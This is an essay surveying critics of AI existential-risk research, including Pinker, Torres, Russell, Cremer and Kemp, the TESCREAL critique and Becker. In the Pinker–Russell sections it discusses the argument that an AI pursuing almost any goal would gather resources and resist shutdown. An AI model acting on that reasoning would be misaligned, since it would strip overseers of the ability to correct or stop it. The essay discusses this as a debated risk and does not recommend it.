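Other critics objected to the prize itself. The ACM Ubiquity contributor asked whether supporters of the treaties against nuclear proliferation and ozone-destroying chemicals were "all mere Luddites". He argued that if innovation is good whatever it does, terrorist networks are among the world's models of best practice. He had some sympathy with ITIF and thought the alarm about vaccines and genetically modified crops was unsubstantiated or bogus, but he wanted ITIF to answer such fears by pointing out their errors. In WBUR's *Blinded By The Shiny New Thing* (2016), the essayist Julie Wittes Schlack similarly wrote that innovation was never important for its own sake.

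These replies are good arguments against the "Luddite" label, but they don't show that AI is one of the harmful inventions, which is what ITIF and its targets disagreed about.

In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed what AI researchers had said about AI risk and found that "sceptics" and "believers" recommended nearly the same policies. Both groups thought that nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, and that a few bright people should probably start on the preliminary problems. The sceptics emphasised the first point and the believers the second.

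Alexander's joke leaves out some real differences, such as how many people should work on the problem and how urgently, but it still makes the award look misdirected. ITIF accused people of obstruction, though most of them were asking for research grants. According to Russell and Tegmark, ITIF even considered long-term safety research unnecessary and likely to reduce AI funding, which went much further than Alexander's sceptics did. The accusation would have been easier to defend a few years later, when some campaigners did ask for a halt.

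### Pinker's case against doomsday thinking

Most of *Enlightenment Now* is a statistical argument that people have become healthier, richer and safer. Pinker adapted its chapter on existential threats into an essay for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. In the book he wrote that "romantics and Luddites" had tended to raise the older alarms, such as overpopulation and pollution, whereas the people who warn of high-tech dangers are often scientists and technologists. He thought these experts were mistaken and that their mistake did harm, but he did not call existential-risk researchers Luddites.

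Pinker took climate change and nuclear war seriously and wanted people to treat them as problems to solve, but he classed extinction by AI with the Y2K computer bug. His first worry was that false alarms can be catastrophic. He wrote that fear of an imaginary "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and that fear of weapons Saddam Hussein did not have served to justify the invasion of Iraq.

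Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres and still defended the field, wrote the most detailed reply, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. Torres (2018) argued that some alarms are useful. For example, warnings about the ozone layer in the 1980s led to the treaty that protected it.

Both are right about their own examples, and the harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond. Russell and Tegmark had counted $25 million in grants for beneficial AI from Musk and the Leverhulme foundation. If the fears were groundless, the donors had wasted that money, which is far less serious than a war. Pinker's examples are a stronger argument against anyone who proposes to stop AI by force.

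He also argued that the probabilities people give for such disasters only reflect their own confidence, and are inflated by a tendency to remember vivid and negative events. Torres responded with an informal survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, in which experts gave a median estimate of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100. That doesn't answer Pinker, because the estimate also only reflects the confidence of the respondents, who had chosen to study the subject. But Pinker's point also counts against his own claim that the exotic risks have "minuscule or unknown probabilities", since nobody can justifiably call an unknown probability minuscule.

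The Y2K comparison has the same limits as when Hal Finney used it against Joy in 2000. Pinker strengthened it by noting that many countries and small businesses made no preparations and had no trouble either. Torres objected that Pinker's own source, a *New York Times* article, had concluded that there were legitimate concerns, and that the repairs later helped financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of September 2001. Pinker has better evidence on the size of the threat, although the unprepared may have used software that others had already fixed. Y2K shows that experts can badly overestimate a technological danger, but not that they have done so with AI. Programmers could at least check for the Y2K bug in advance by setting a computer's clock forward.

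### A limited supply of worry

Pinker's second worry was that people have "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety", so each exotic threat dilutes their concern about the real ones. Money and researchers are limited, but Torres replied that the newer threats were not exotic, because most serious analyses of emerging technologies found that these could endanger humanity's long-term survival more than climate change or nuclear war. If so, the newer threats deserved a large share of the budget, so this dispute too depends on how big the risks are.

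People may not have a fixed budget of anxiety. Pinker's essay cites a 2013 survey of 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, which *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) describes in full. People who thought extinction more likely were also more concerned about global problems in general, with a correlation of 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match. Perhaps anxious people worry about everything, but the result doesn't support the idea that fearing one threat makes people worry less about others.

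Pinker used the survey to support his third and greatest worry, fatalism. He asked why people who believe humanity is "screwed" would give up fossil fuels or press governments about nuclear weapons, rather than eat, drink and be merry. He reported that most respondents who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed with a gloomy statement that people have to put themselves and their loved ones first.

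He reported the figure correctly, but the rest of the survey makes it much less alarming. The table shows the percentage of respondents who agreed with each statement, according to how likely they thought each disaster was in the next hundred years.

| Statement | End of our way of life: under 50% | End of our way of life: 50% or more | Extinction: under 50% | Extinction: 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
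| The future looks grim, so look after ourselves and those we love | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| Enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 35 | 33 | 32 | 38 |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |
| Hope rests with a growing movement for a fairer, more peaceful world | 70 | 66 | 69 | 65 |

The majority Pinker cites is 52 percent, compared with 42 percent among people who were less worried. The second statement is closer to "eat, drink and be merry". People who expected our way of life to end were slightly less likely to agree with it, and those who expected extinction were somewhat more likely to. Support for transforming the way we live was almost the same in every group. At least 37 percent of the people who put the chance of extinction at 50 percent or more must have agreed with both the first and third statements, so wanting to look after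 their families did not stop them from wanting to change the world.

The survey therefore links pessimism to a moderate turn inwards, but shows no sharp drop in the wish to act. Even that link may not be causal, since stressed people were also more inclined to expect extinction. The survey also included no questions about superintelligence or about what respondents had actually done. Torres described the opposite reaction, having joined the field out of fear, but one person's experience is no better evidence than the survey. Pinker's warning about fatalism is a reasonable hypothesis, but his own source does little to support it.

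### Would a superintelligence be that stupid?

Pinker also denied that the AI danger was real. He thought stories in which machines want to rule confuse intelligence with dominance. The two go together in people because humans evolved by competing, he argued, but a designed machine need not want power. In other stories, a machine does terrible damage while pursuing a harmless goal, such as making paperclips. Pinker replied that this would require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI to foolishly give it control of the world without testing it. The AI would also have to be able to rewire brains but unable to understand what people meant by their instructions.

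Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, recalls a panel in Brussels in October 2017 at which he tried to pre-empt the first of these arguments. He explained the difference between an AI's final goals and its instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means to the final ones. A machine with almost any final goal would have some reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, even if power was not one of its final goals. To Häggström's dismay, Pinker repeated the argument minutes later.

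Pinker addressed the argument that an AI would protect itself in order to achieve its goal in a debate with Russell, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He said that his phone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings because this serves the colony. Neither example does much to counter the argument. A phone makes no plans, and the bee's behaviour fits the argument because it sacrifices itself only when that serves its goal. An AI that had to keep running to achieve its goal would have a reason to resist being shut down.

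The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*, found a tension between Pinker's two arguments against fears about AI. Pinker dismissed the fear that an AI would seek power by separating intelligence from motives. But he dismissed the fear that it would turn everything into paperclips by claiming that an intelligent machine would understand and respect what people want, which ties motives to intelligence again. Aaronson pointed out that people often use great intelligence for base or bizarre ends. He admired the book and thought more ordinary threats were much more imminent than AI, so he had no stake in defending the field.

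The tension is a serious flaw. An AI could fully understand that its makers did not intend an outcome and still have no motive to avoid it. Pinker answered in the debate that a machine pursuing one goal regardless of everything else is "self-evidently unintelligent", but that only redefines the word and would not make the machine less dangerous.

Pinker's point about the engineers was stronger, because real products do have many goals. He observed that a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference. A designer could list a thousand things people care about and omit a million more, such as the colour of the sky, and a powerful enough machine would sacrifice the omitted things to do better on the listed ones. Testing might not reveal the omission. Intel, for example, tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still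 sold it with an arithmetic error.

Russell also had an example of experts deploying a system with the wrong objective, a mistake Pinker thought they were too sensible to make. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, had told Russell that nobody would deploy a powerful system worldwide with the wrong objective. When Russell asked about the company's practice of choosing content to maximise clicks, LeCun said Facebook had dropped it years earlier because it was the wrong objective.

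Russell did not think extinction by AI was particularly plausible. He expected early warnings, after which people would either fix the problem or restrict further development. He disagreed with Pinker about whether engineers could avoid a failure that nobody was allowed to discuss. Pinker feared that the same reasoning could justify spending any amount on any imaginable danger, even an outbreak of "toxic killer gerbils". Russell answered that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding such gerbils, someone ought to ask whether it was a good idea. His reply distinguishes AI, which people are spending heavily to develop, from an arbitrary fantasy, but does not show how probable a disaster is.

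### Nuclear power and modified crops

In the same debate, Pinker made a better case than ITIF had that alarm does harm. He argued that fear had led many countries to abandon or neglect nuclear power, which could have replaced much of the coal that warms the planet and pollutes the air. It had also led governments to overregulate or ban genetically modified crops, which could improve nutrition and reduce the use of water and pesticides.

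Russell agreed that the world had lost the benefits of nuclear power but blamed the accident at Chernobyl. He argued that the industry, which had insisted its reactors were safe, shrank because it paid too little attention to the risks. By this account, people who point out dangers early protect the technology.

The history of nuclear power supports both men. Greater caution might have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but the reaction to it was out of proportion, given how many people die from burning fossil fuels. Genetically modified crops are a stronger example for Pinker, because they met fierce resistance without any comparable accident. They show that alarm can hold back a useful technology, though in their case it did so more through law and public hostility than through nervous investors. Whether a warning does this or prevents another Chernobyl depends on whether the danger is real,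 so pointing out that warnings can deter useful work does not remove the need to assess the risk.

### Who were the pessimists?

Torres also accused Pinker of careless scholarship, and repeated the accusation in *Salon* in January 2019. Pinker had quoted Eric Zencey, a political economist, on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Zencey told Torres that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context", because he did believe in a coming ecological disaster. Likewise, the *New York Times* writer who called humanity "screwed" was reviewing a book about nuclear weapons, a threat that Pinker considered real.

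Pinker replied in an email that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He wrote that he had used the quotations as apt sayings and had not claimed that the people he quoted agreed with him. That is a fair defence of the Zencey quotation, since apocalyptic thinking can be seductive even if the danger is real. He was less convincing about Russell, whom he had listed among the AI experts who dismissed the threat. Pinker pointed to Russell's stated reasons for optimism, but a person can be hopeful about solving a problem without dismissing it. He also suggested that Torres was attacking the book to protect a career built on warning about AI, which has no bearing on whether the quotations were fair.

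Torres's more important objection was to Pinker's contrast between optimists and pessimists. Many of the people most worried about extinction were transhumanists, who feared a catastrophe partly because they expected so much from technology. Pinker answered that Torres was writing "from a different planet". His own examples of progress suggest that he wanted far less from technology than the transhumanists he was calling pessimists. They were protecting the Earth, eradicating particular diseases, reducing war and autocracy, and extending education and human rights.

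## 2007 to 2026: Critics who call the field politically reactionary

ITIF accused people who warn about AI of having too little faith in technology, but critics on the left have usually accused them of having too much. These critics say that existential-risk researchers share the ambitions of the billionaires who fund them, worry about imaginary machines while real people suffer, and would let a small elite choose humanity's future. Techno-optimists later accused the researchers of holding the technology industry back.

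### Carrico and the language of security

Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric, wanted people to use technology to deepen democracy, and democracy to make sure technology benefits everyone. He was a close friend of James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist who had helped run the World Transhumanist Association. In 2007, Carrico argued with readers on his blog, Amor Mundi, about what he called "superlative" talk of technology, which promises immortality, unlimited wealth or superhuman machines.

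Carrico did not object to democratic debate about risks, including existential ones, but he thought the discussion of existential risk had taken on "the reactionary coloration of Terror and Security discourse". He argued that futurists who wanted to look serious dwelt on exaggerated dangers, which helped governments to concentrate police power and hand money to the rich in the name of defence.

Carrico had some grounds for this. Bostrom had urged people in a 2002 paper to pursue surveillance vigorously, and Kurzweil had wanted computer-assisted policing. But Carrico did not name a law, a police power or a defence contract that had resulted from the warnings, so his claim about their effects was a guess, much like ITIF's later claim about investors.

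A commenter signing as "Utilitarian" summarized Carrico's position in ten points and answered each. Utilitarian agreed with Carrico about a good deal, including that the libertarian ideologues among transhumanists were frustrating and that nanotechnology enthusiasts neglected politics. But Utilitarian suspected that part of Carrico's complaint was only that transhumanists did not share his belief that democracy is good in itself. The same disagreement recurs in later criticism from the left, because someone who values democracy only for its results may accept rule by experts when the stakes are high enough.

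Carrico and Utilitarian disagreed most about whether the danger existed. Carrico put the probability of the AI scenarios close to zero and would not discuss dates until their advocates defined "intelligent". Utilitarian wanted a systematic survey of AI researchers' opinions, like the surveys of climate experts for the UN's climate panel. If Carrico was right about the odds, the popularity of the warnings needed another explanation, and a political one was plausible, but the motives he suspected would not reduce the danger if he was wrong.

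Another reader feared fanaticism and quoted a 1959 interview in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell discussed burning heretics. Russell advised people to act only on what they think is probably true, and to hold back even then if a mistake would be utterly disastrous. Burning a heretic was therefore wrong if there was even the slightest chance that the theology was false. Utilitarian replied that acting only on probable truths would rule out nearly all political activity, since the chance that one person's efforts change a policy is closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. The objection is fair, but it does not answer Russell's warning about disastrous mistakes. That warning applies to anyone who would use violence to stop AI, even someone who thinks the danger probable, but not to a donation to AI safety research, which is no disaster if the fears are groundless.

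Carrico also relied on insults, calling Yudkowsky the would-be high priest of a "Robot Cult". He complained that Bostrom, whom he liked and considered an original thinker, gave the group undeserved respectability. The commenter Utilitarian described the group's supporters differently, writing that many of the people worried about AI "just want to be very effective altruists" and had come from work on global poverty, ethics and climate change. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good, did not yet exist under that name.

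### Links to neoreaction

Later critics found a more specific reason to call the field reactionary. Neoreaction, the anti-democratic movement around Curtis Yarvin, developed on some of the same websites as the warnings about AI. *Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction*, from It's Her Factory, even classes TESCREAL, Gebru and Torres's name for transhumanism and its relatives, as the form of neoreaction that leans towards analytic philosophy. By this definition, every transhumanist and effective altruist is a neoreactionary, whatever they think of democracy.

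The clearest personal link between the field and reactionary politics is Michael Anissimov, who had called nanotechnology in human hands a bad idea. In an October 2007 post that a reader quoted to Carrico, he described a network of transhumanists who were in close contact and wanted to live forever, though some hid it in public. Anissimov became media director of the Singularity Institute. By 2013 he was writing for More Right, a neoreactionary blog, and he later published a guide to the movement's case against democracy. His endorsement of neoreaction does not show that his employer or colleagues agreed with him.

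Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote before he founded LessWrong, and in 2010 he publicly debated Robin Hanson about how to govern. The debate is evidence of disagreement as well as contact. Critics can still fault the rationalists, as members of the LessWrong community call themselves, for giving opponents of democracy a patient hearing they would not have found elsewhere.

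Money is a further link, since the investor Peter Thiel funded both the Singularity Institute and Yarvin's software company. In the interview *Left Transhumanism*, Hughes recalls that when Thiel's money started to reach the World Transhumanist Association, people there began talking about seasteading, or founding new societies on platforms at sea. Hughes wanted longer life for everyone, not just for people who could fly to an island with unregulated medicine. His account suggests that a donor can change what a group talks about. But seasteading is a libertarian plan to escape government, not a plan to restore monarchy. Thiel's funding also did not lead to lasting agreement, since he now accuses people who want to restrain AI of preparing the way for a world government.

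LessWrong's surveys are the best evidence about ordinary members' politics. In the early 2010s Scott Alexander, who ran them, found that most respondents called themselves liberal, socialist or libertarian, and that neoreactionaries made up a few percent at most. The surveys were voluntary, so the figures are rough, but a group that small did not dominate the site. Alexander wrote a long rebuttal of neoreaction in 2013. When a technology journalist linked the movement to LessWrong that year, Yudkowsky denied any alliance and placed the site on the side of the Enlightenment, which neoreactionaries reject.

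There is therefore evidence of one convert to neoreaction on the Institute's staff, one shared donor and a good deal of shared reading, but not of any endorsement of neoreaction by Yudkowsky, Bostrom or the organisations they founded. The science writer Adam Becker calls Vice-President JD Vance a disciple of Yarvin, but Vance did not get his politics from research on human extinction.

### Cremer and Kemp on the "techno-utopian approach"

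Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote as members of the field, and they have no quarrel with studying extinction, which they call commendable and overdue. Their paper first circulated in 2021. In a later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that one school of thought has dominated the subject since Bostrom's early papers. They call it the "techno-utopian approach" and identify three beliefs behind it:

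- transhumanism, which values posthuman ways of living
- total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of well-being and so favours creating as many happy people as possible
- strong longtermism, which holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is best for the very distant future

Together, the three beliefs imply that nearly all the value in the universe lies in a posthuman future that only technological progress can reach, and that losing this future would be the worst possible outcome, whatever the cause. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that failing to reach "technological maturity" could be an existential catastrophe. He described technological maturity as nearly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Other writers define an existential catastrophe more abstractly, as the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average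 value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can use such a definition without first deciding what is valuable. The table compares Bostrom's definition with a simpler one that counts only the end of the human species.

| Outcome | Catastrophe under Bostrom's definition? | Human extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war kills everyone | Yes | Yes |
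| People live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology | Yes | No |
| People willingly become posthuman and no *Homo sapiens* remain | Not if the posthuman future is a good one | Yes |
| A plague kills a tenth of humanity and civilisation recovers | No | No |

The second and third answers in the middle column would surprise most people, and they also affect policy. Suppose that a permanent ban on advanced AI would lower the risk of extinction by two percentage points and raise the chance of permanent stagnation by five. Under Bostrom's definition, the ban raises existential risk by three points, but if only extinction counts, it lowers the risk by two. An analyst who reports the first result as a neutral finding about risk is relying on an unstated preference for technology. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the causes of extinction and global disaster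 separately from the question of which futures are good.

This bias favours technology, so the paper is further evidence against the charge of Luddism. The bias also matters less than it may seem when the danger is an AI that kills everyone, because that outcome is a catastrophe whether or not one values posthumans.

Cremer and Kemp support their claim that the approach is unrepresentative with two surveys. In one, 23.6 percent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In the other, from 2007, 90 percent of the 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who replied were men, with a median age in the early thirties. Neither survey is very strong evidence. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that philosophers have no consensus on moral theory, so a field built on a rival theory might be just as unrepresentative. The second survey describes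 transhumanists, and many existential-risk researchers are not transhumanists. Cremer and Kemp also admit that a rare view can still be correct.

Cremer and Kemp's democratic objection applies even if the view is right. Following the political theorist Hélène Landemore, they define an elite as people with decision-making power whom a random draw from the population would be unlikely to select. Existential-risk scholars do not make laws, but Cremer and Kemp show that politicians listen to them. A report by the UN Secretary-General discussed existential risk, Boris Johnson referred to the philosopher Toby Ord when he was prime minister, and a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, passes scholars' advice to the British government. Most of the research takes place in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco area, funded by very rich donors. If these scholars misjudge a risk,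 their advice could do harm, which Cremer and Kemp call "response risk".

They recommend more varied research, surveys of what people want from the future, and public deliberation about which risks are worth taking. These proposals are sensible, and they do not favour AI developers. A company that builds a machine with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone has not asked the public either. Häggström applies the same principle to the builders when he demands that a solid majority of the world's people agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Democracy still leaves one of the problems longtermists set out to solve, because future generations cannot vote and a majority of the living might accept a gamble at their expense.

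Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) builds on Cremer and Kemp but is much harsher, using the phrase "intellectual charlatanism". He claims that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* assumes any intelligent machine will want to dominate, and objects that a program built to pursue a set goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. Like Pinker, he overlooks Bostrom's point that a machine may seek power merely as a means to its goal.

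### TESCREAL and eugenics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on how AI harms marginalised people, coined the acronym TESCREAL with Torres, who had defended the field against Pinker in 2018 and then turned against it. The acronym covers seven outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect the Singularity and hope to steer it, and cosmists want intelligent life to spread through space. In June 2023, Torres (2023) argued in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that people who celebrate AI and people who fear it both took their ideas from these outlooks.

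The full argument is in a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres, which Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They ask why so many companies are trying to build AGI, a goal that nobody has defined well. They argue that an engineer can test a bridge or a translation program against its specification but cannot test the safety of a machine that is supposed to do everything. Since engineering does not explain the ambition, they look to ideology, which they trace to eugenics.

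Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's account of two waves of eugenics. In the first, in the early twentieth century, eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, often by force. The second came with modern genetics and relied on the choices of individual parents. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the second wave and believe that the old prejudices about race, class, disability and intelligence survived into the effort to build AGI. They want researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead of AGI.

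Critics who look for eugenic ideas among the founders of existential-risk research can cite some well-documented history. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, among the ways a civilisation might decline, though he expected other developments to make this irrelevant long before it took effect. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s.

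The history supports a narrower conclusion than the one Gebru and Torres draw. Forced sterilisation by the state was wrong in a way that an adult taking a drug to improve her own memory is not, even if both involve a wish for more intelligent people. A critic may still object to such drugs, for example because they would widen the gap between rich and poor, but that objection needs its own argument. Huxley's beliefs about heredity also have no bearing on whether superintelligence will kill everyone.

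The acronym also groups together people who want opposite things. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI developed as fast as possible, for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. The label also fits Yudkowsky, who wants AI development to stop. Torres can explain this as a disagreement among people whose ideas share an origin, and they do share one. But knowing that someone is a TESCREAList doesn't help predict whether they would speed AI up or ban it. Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative at all. It does help with the history of the ideas, since many of the same people took part in several of the seven movements.

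Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh answered Gebru and Torres from the left in the 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They shared some of the criticisms of the seven philosophies and of Silicon Valley's rich, but argued that each philosophy has a progressive wing that the critics ignore, and that blaming a hidden network of elites is what conspiracy theorists do. In 2025 they set out an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" in *Are We Living in Fast Times*, on the podcast Bungacast.

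Their point about the progressive wing is a good one. Hughes belongs to it himself and has argued for decades that governments should make enhancement safe and available to everybody. An ideology that attracts both him and Thiel does not dictate a person's politics. The accusation of conspiracy theorizing is weaker, because Gebru and Torres can point to public overlaps in memberships, donors and citations, and those links can matter even if nobody plotted anything.

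Another reply, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, applies the critics' own method to them. It argues that much of what Gebru and Torres write about the movement's supposed end-times beliefs echoes Christian theologians of the early and mid twentieth century who attacked the idea of inevitable progress. Even if true, this does not refute Gebru and Torres, just as Huxley's presidency does not refute transhumanists.

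The argument about eugenics has since spread beyond discussion of the acronym. Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, reviews a book that treats AI systems as sources of discrimination and dismisses both the hype about AI and the predictions of doom. Discrimination by existing systems is a serious problem whichever side is right about superintelligence, and a government could address both discrimination and the risks of superintelligence.

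After a live microphone caught Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about living longer, the transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2025) made a related distinction in a response titled "Autocracy, Not Transhumanism, Is the Real Threat" (*Archive September 2025*). Wanting a longer life is not evidence of authoritarian views. But the two subjects are more closely connected than the title implies, because death has ended many dictatorships, and a treatment for ageing could keep a dictator in office for centuries.

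### Gleiberman on caution as "inoculation"

Most critics in this tradition consider researchers' fear of AI sincere but misguided. Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, thinks it is also useful. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism and describes talk of safety as "inoculation". On this analogy, a movement protects its favourite technologies against later attack by admitting their dangers early, just as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ so that it can resist the real one.

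Gleiberman's best evidence of a deliberate strategy is a document from 2002. In it, Hughes advised transhumanists that they would win more public support if they dropped their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots", worked to make new technologies safe and accepted a role for government in sharing them fairly. Gleiberman says transhumanists then presented their aims as humanitarian in two ways. Some promised to save lives, like the anti-ageing campaigner Aubrey de Grey, who compared curing ageing favourably with feeding the hungry. Others promised to protect future generations from extinction. In Gleiberman's account, effective altruists drew people in by promoting malaria nets and then told the most committed members that AI and the far future mattered more.

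Gleiberman argues that the goal of building the technologies stayed the same. In 2015 Bostrom told a journalist that it would be "a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. Gleiberman also notices that Bostrom contradicted himself by saying superintelligence would arrive unless some disaster destroyed humanity first, yet listing permanent stagnation as a risk, which makes sense only if progress can stop. Telling people that a technology is inevitable discourages them from considering whether to do without it.

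These quotations are accurate, and they refute the charge that Bostrom in 2015 or Soares in 2018 was a Luddite. They also show that someone can call for safety while badly wanting the dangerous technology. OpenAI's founding is an example of the effect Gleiberman describes, since worry about AI helped fund a laboratory that builds it.

Inoculation is much less convincing as an account of motives. Hughes's document shows only what one transhumanist recommended, and Yudkowsky's change of mind in 2002 meant giving up the project he had founded an institute to carry out. The theory is also hard to test, because it counts optimistic transhumanists as promoting the technology and frightened ones as promoting it more cleverly. A transhumanist who asked everyone to stop could refute it, since nobody protects a product by campaigning to have it banned, and Yudkowsky and Soares have since asked everyone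 to stop.

Gleiberman also argues, following the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, that writers shift the burden of proof. They begin with "if", as in "if someone builds a superintelligence", and then treat the possibility as a reason for urgent action, so that sceptics have to prove it will never happen. In 2003, for example, Bostrom wrote that there was no warrant for dismissing the possibility of machines more intelligent than people within fifty years. Her warning that speculation can crowd out known problems is fair. But Bostrom asked only for serious attention, which takes little effort, and the possibility looks far less speculative now than it did then.

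### Becker's attack and the charge of religion

Becker, who has a doctorate in cosmology, brought most of these criticisms together in *More Everything Forever* (2025), a book about the futures that Silicon Valley's rich say they want. In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix, 2025), he says technology billionaires have found a philosophy that lets them believe their interests coincide with humanity's. He argues that they expect AI to become superintelligent and carry them to "an interstellar paradise", so they no longer feel bound by law, ethics or even death. He calls their political project both libertarian, because it would dismantle government, and authoritarian, because a few business leaders and eventually a machine would rule.

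Becker mainly targets the billionaires, but he also criticizes rationalists and effective altruists. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf praises "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", Becker's hostile review in *The Atlantic* of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The charge is that people who predict all-powerful machines unwittingly help companies to sell their products as immensely powerful. The predictions may have that effect, but a company is unlikely to choose advertising that calls for it to be shut down.

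In an interview with Riley in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, Becker called Yudkowsky a true believer who argues in good faith. Riley suggested that "techno-fascism" differs from older fascism because it looks to the future instead of the past. Becker disagreed and said "it's just fascism". He thought the people in his book reject modernity, since they want to replace the normal scientific evaluation of claims with a new religion modelled on old ones.

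This is the most literal version of the claim that the field is reactionary, and it stretches the word "fascist" too far. Someone who makes confident forecasts without good evidence is reasoning badly, but fascists also suppress opposition, glorify the nation or its leader and use violence. Becker's argument about scientific method offers no evidence of these. The word might apply to some of the politicians and investors he discusses, on other evidence, but not to a researcher who overestimates the odds of an AI disaster.

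People outside the left also compare transhumanism to religion. In September 2025 the journalist Matt Taibbi, a critic of liberal institutions, published an interview with the psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty, *On the "Ersatz Religion" of Transhumanism* (Taibbi, 2025). Kheriaty called transhumanism an "ersatz religion" in conflict with human nature. The next day More replied with *More Misrepresentations of Transhumanism*, saying in the subtitle that the two men "get it wrong". More was defending the movement against people who objected to changing human nature, whereas Becker and Gebru attacked it over wealth and power.

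More has defended his definition of transhumanism since the 1980s. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, a scholarly article on the movement's many factions, describes the effort as futile because other thinkers, such as Bostrom, have become more influential. This argument limits what anyone can achieve by appealing to the true meaning of transhumanism, since More can correct a critic who misreports his views but cannot speak for a billionaire who uses the same word.

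### Did Becker contradict himself?

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade who edited a book on global catastrophic risks with Bostrom, wrote the angriest reply to Becker, *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026). He accuses Becker of breaking the most basic rule of logic by calling superintelligent AI an impossible fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to stop companies from developing it. He compares this to fearing vampires. He sees the same contradiction in Becker's claims that people are not leaving Earth and that trying to leave will waste resources.

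The accusation fails because an attempt can do harm even if it cannot succeed. Let *p* be the chance that someone builds a superintelligence, *D* the damage it would do, and *C* the damage done by trying. The expected harm is *pD* + *C*, which is still *C* if *p* is zero. An alchemist who tries to turn lead into gold can poison the river with mercury, so his neighbours can consistently want to stop him even though they know he will never make gold.

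Becker's complaints in the interview with Hendrix are nearly all about *C*. Data centres use enormous amounts of energy, some of it from coal. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, have suggested that AGI will solve climate change, which gives people an excuse not to solve it now. Officials who believe that AI can already do most of a government's work may dismiss the staff, and the harm then arises because the AI is less capable than they believe. The argument about space is similar. If nobody can settle Mars, all the money spent on trying is wasted, whereas a successful colony would at least give something back.

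Becker's position on *p* is also less absolute than Ćirković makes it. He told Riley that "foolish and ultimately doomed to failure" described only the naive ideas of intelligence behind the present effort to build an AI, not the quest itself. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* likewise summarises his book as finding the billionaires' vision "implausible". Ćirković would be right if Becker had asked for rules meant only to prevent a superintelligence from taking over, but Ćirković quotes no passage in which Becker does so.

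Becker's position is consistent but not necessarily correct. He told Hendrix flatly that AGI was not coming in the way its builders think, giving as a reason that the term is ill-defined. But a machine can be dangerous without meeting a definition, and AI has advanced a great deal since he spoke. Which remedy makes sense also depends on *p*. Carbon taxes and limits on billionaires' wealth would reduce *C*, but if *p* is substantial and *D* is everyone's death, they would leave most of the danger in place.

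Ćirković has a better objection to Becker's argument about Mars. Becker writes that in an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs, people would be better off staying on Earth than moving to the Mars base Elon Musk wants, because everyone on Mars would die without supplies. Ćirković answers that a colony would depend on Earth only at first, as children depend on their parents. He gives no date for independence, but he is right that a judgement about the first base does not settle the value of a later one. He is less successful against Becker's view that global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war need social rather than technical solutions. Ćirković quotes the novelist Ursula Le Guin to show that "technology" covers far more than machines. Even if laws and treaties count as technology, persuading people to adopt them is a different task from building a faster computer.

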